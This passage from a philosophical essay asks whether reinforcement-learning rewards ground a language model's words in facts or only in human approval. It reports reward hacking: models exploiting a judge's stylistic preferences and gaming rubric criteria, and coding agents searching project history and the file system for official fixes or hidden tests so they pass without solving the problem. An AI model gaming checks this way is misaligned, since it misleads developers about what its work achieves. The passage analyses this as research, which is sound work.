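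### Late and meagre feedback that depends on the facts

Liang and colleagues' comparison separates when feedback is given from what the evaluator knows. The better feedback came later, after the outcome. Like the ordinary feedback, it was a choice between two conversations, and there seems to have been no more of it. If promptness or quantity had been what mattered, the chatbot trained on the later feedback should have done no better than the other.

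*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* offers a similar comparison for the richness of feedback. A mark from 0 to 10 can carry about 3.5 bits, and a pass or fail at most 1. Training on the marks slightly increased the share of false claims, while training on pass or fail cut it by more than a third. The comparison is imperfect because the marks were for overall quality, not only accuracy. But the researchers also had the same second model mark accuracy from 0 to 10, using the same documents, and the model being trained learned to exploit the second model's tendency to give certain styles higher marks.

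These experiments measured how accurate or useful the answers were, not whether the models' words refer to anything. They bear on grounding through the teleosemantic view. The girl whose parents only held up green and red cards and the one whose parents replied only in the evening were imaginary, but here real training favoured more accurate behaviour when the feedback depended on the facts, even though it was late or contained little information.

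### What the objection still covers

When a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass a test, a program that crashes earns no reward, even if a human rater would have admired it. The objection that models learn only what people approve of, rather than what is true, doesn't apply to this kind of training, so critics who raise it must now specify which part of a model's training they mean.

Much of the training still fits her description. No test can determine whether a letter of condolence has the right tone or whether someone should resign. In a further stage of training, DeepSeek used reward models to score its finished model's answers to general requests. One of these reward models learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. DeepSeek used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that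 using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Rubrics only partly fill this gap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers without the rubrics preferred the original. Training had made the model better at meeting the listed criteria but not better overall.

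### Passing without doing the task

A model can pass tests without doing what they are supposed to test, so a critic can object that tests are no better. Gui gave coding models hard problems from software projects, in a setting where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some looked through the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers did leak.

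If a model earns its reward by finding the official repair, the reward selects for states that carry information about where the repair is, and no longer for states that carry information about the fault in the program. The repair's location is also a fact about the world, and the reward still doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

Cheating therefore makes it less certain what a verifiable reward grounds words in, but it doesn't support the claim that the reward grounds them only in approval. Developers can reduce cheating by closing off the shortcuts. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered a lack of shortcuts the most important quality of a training task, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that developers seldom release the reward in a form that others can rerun, so outsiders often can't tell whether it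 matched what the model did.

### Who writes the answer key

People also choose the tests and write the answers, so the feedback may still depend on their approval, only at an earlier step. Wojciech Kryszak made a similar point in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post. He compared a fine-tuned model with a simple automatic controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, and argued that people tune both and judge whether they succeed.

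But choosing a question is different from deciding its answer. A teacher who sets the problem about numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 has decided what her class will work on, but she can't make the answer 41 by preferring it. If she puts 41 in the answer key, she has made a mistake about numbers. Parents also decide which words to teach, but when a mother wants her daughter to learn the names of farm animals, "goat" is still a word about goats and not about her wishes. Kryszak's comparison is also a weaker objection than he suggests, because a defender of teleosemantics could accept that part of the controller has the function of carrying information about the oven's temperature, and that wouldn't give the oven a mind.

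The objection is stronger when the answer key depends on what someone believes. A program that compares "1453" with the key cannot check when Constantinople fell. It relies on whoever wrote the key, like a rater who looked up the date once and applied it consistently. If the key repeats a popular mistake, the program will reward that mistake every time. Web pages have the same weakness, and *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a saved copy can reward a model for confidently giving an outdated fact. Some developers now check against the live web instead. A test that runs a program depends less on belief, because the developers may not know in advance whether the program will work.

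### Beyond sums and programs

Even a perfect test might ground only the words it covers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about ratings has this limit, which should apply to tests too.

Tests of accuracy suggest that success in mathematics and programming doesn't reliably carry over to factual questions. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the extra training in reasoning. On questions that needed long factual answers, 44.7% of R1's claims had support, compared with 55.0% of V3's. The drop was larger for another pair of models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more false answers on three tests after this kind of training, and suggests that rewarding only the final answer may leave errors in the reasoning uncorrected. The models in these comparisons differed in more than one way, so the rewards may not be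 the only cause. Even if a model becomes less accurate about a subject, its words can still refer to that subject.

It is debatable whether success at mathematics grounds number words in numbers. A state can carry information about whether a program runs or crashes, because that is an event in the world, but the number 40 doesn't cause anything. Defenders of the teleosemantic view would need to explain how a state can carry information about numbers, though they face the same problem with a child's "forty" as with a model's.

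Checks that cover more of the world should ground more words. A reward for getting biographies right involves people and places, and a reward for finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website involves at least the listings on that copy. There is also some evidence that training in one area can improve accuracy in others. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping, then tested one on unrelated questions that often lead models to make things up. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on ratings given with hindsight, and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. This modest gain doesn't show that a check on televisions can ground a word like "siege". For that word, a text-only model still depends on what people have written and on raters or answer keys that draw on the same books.
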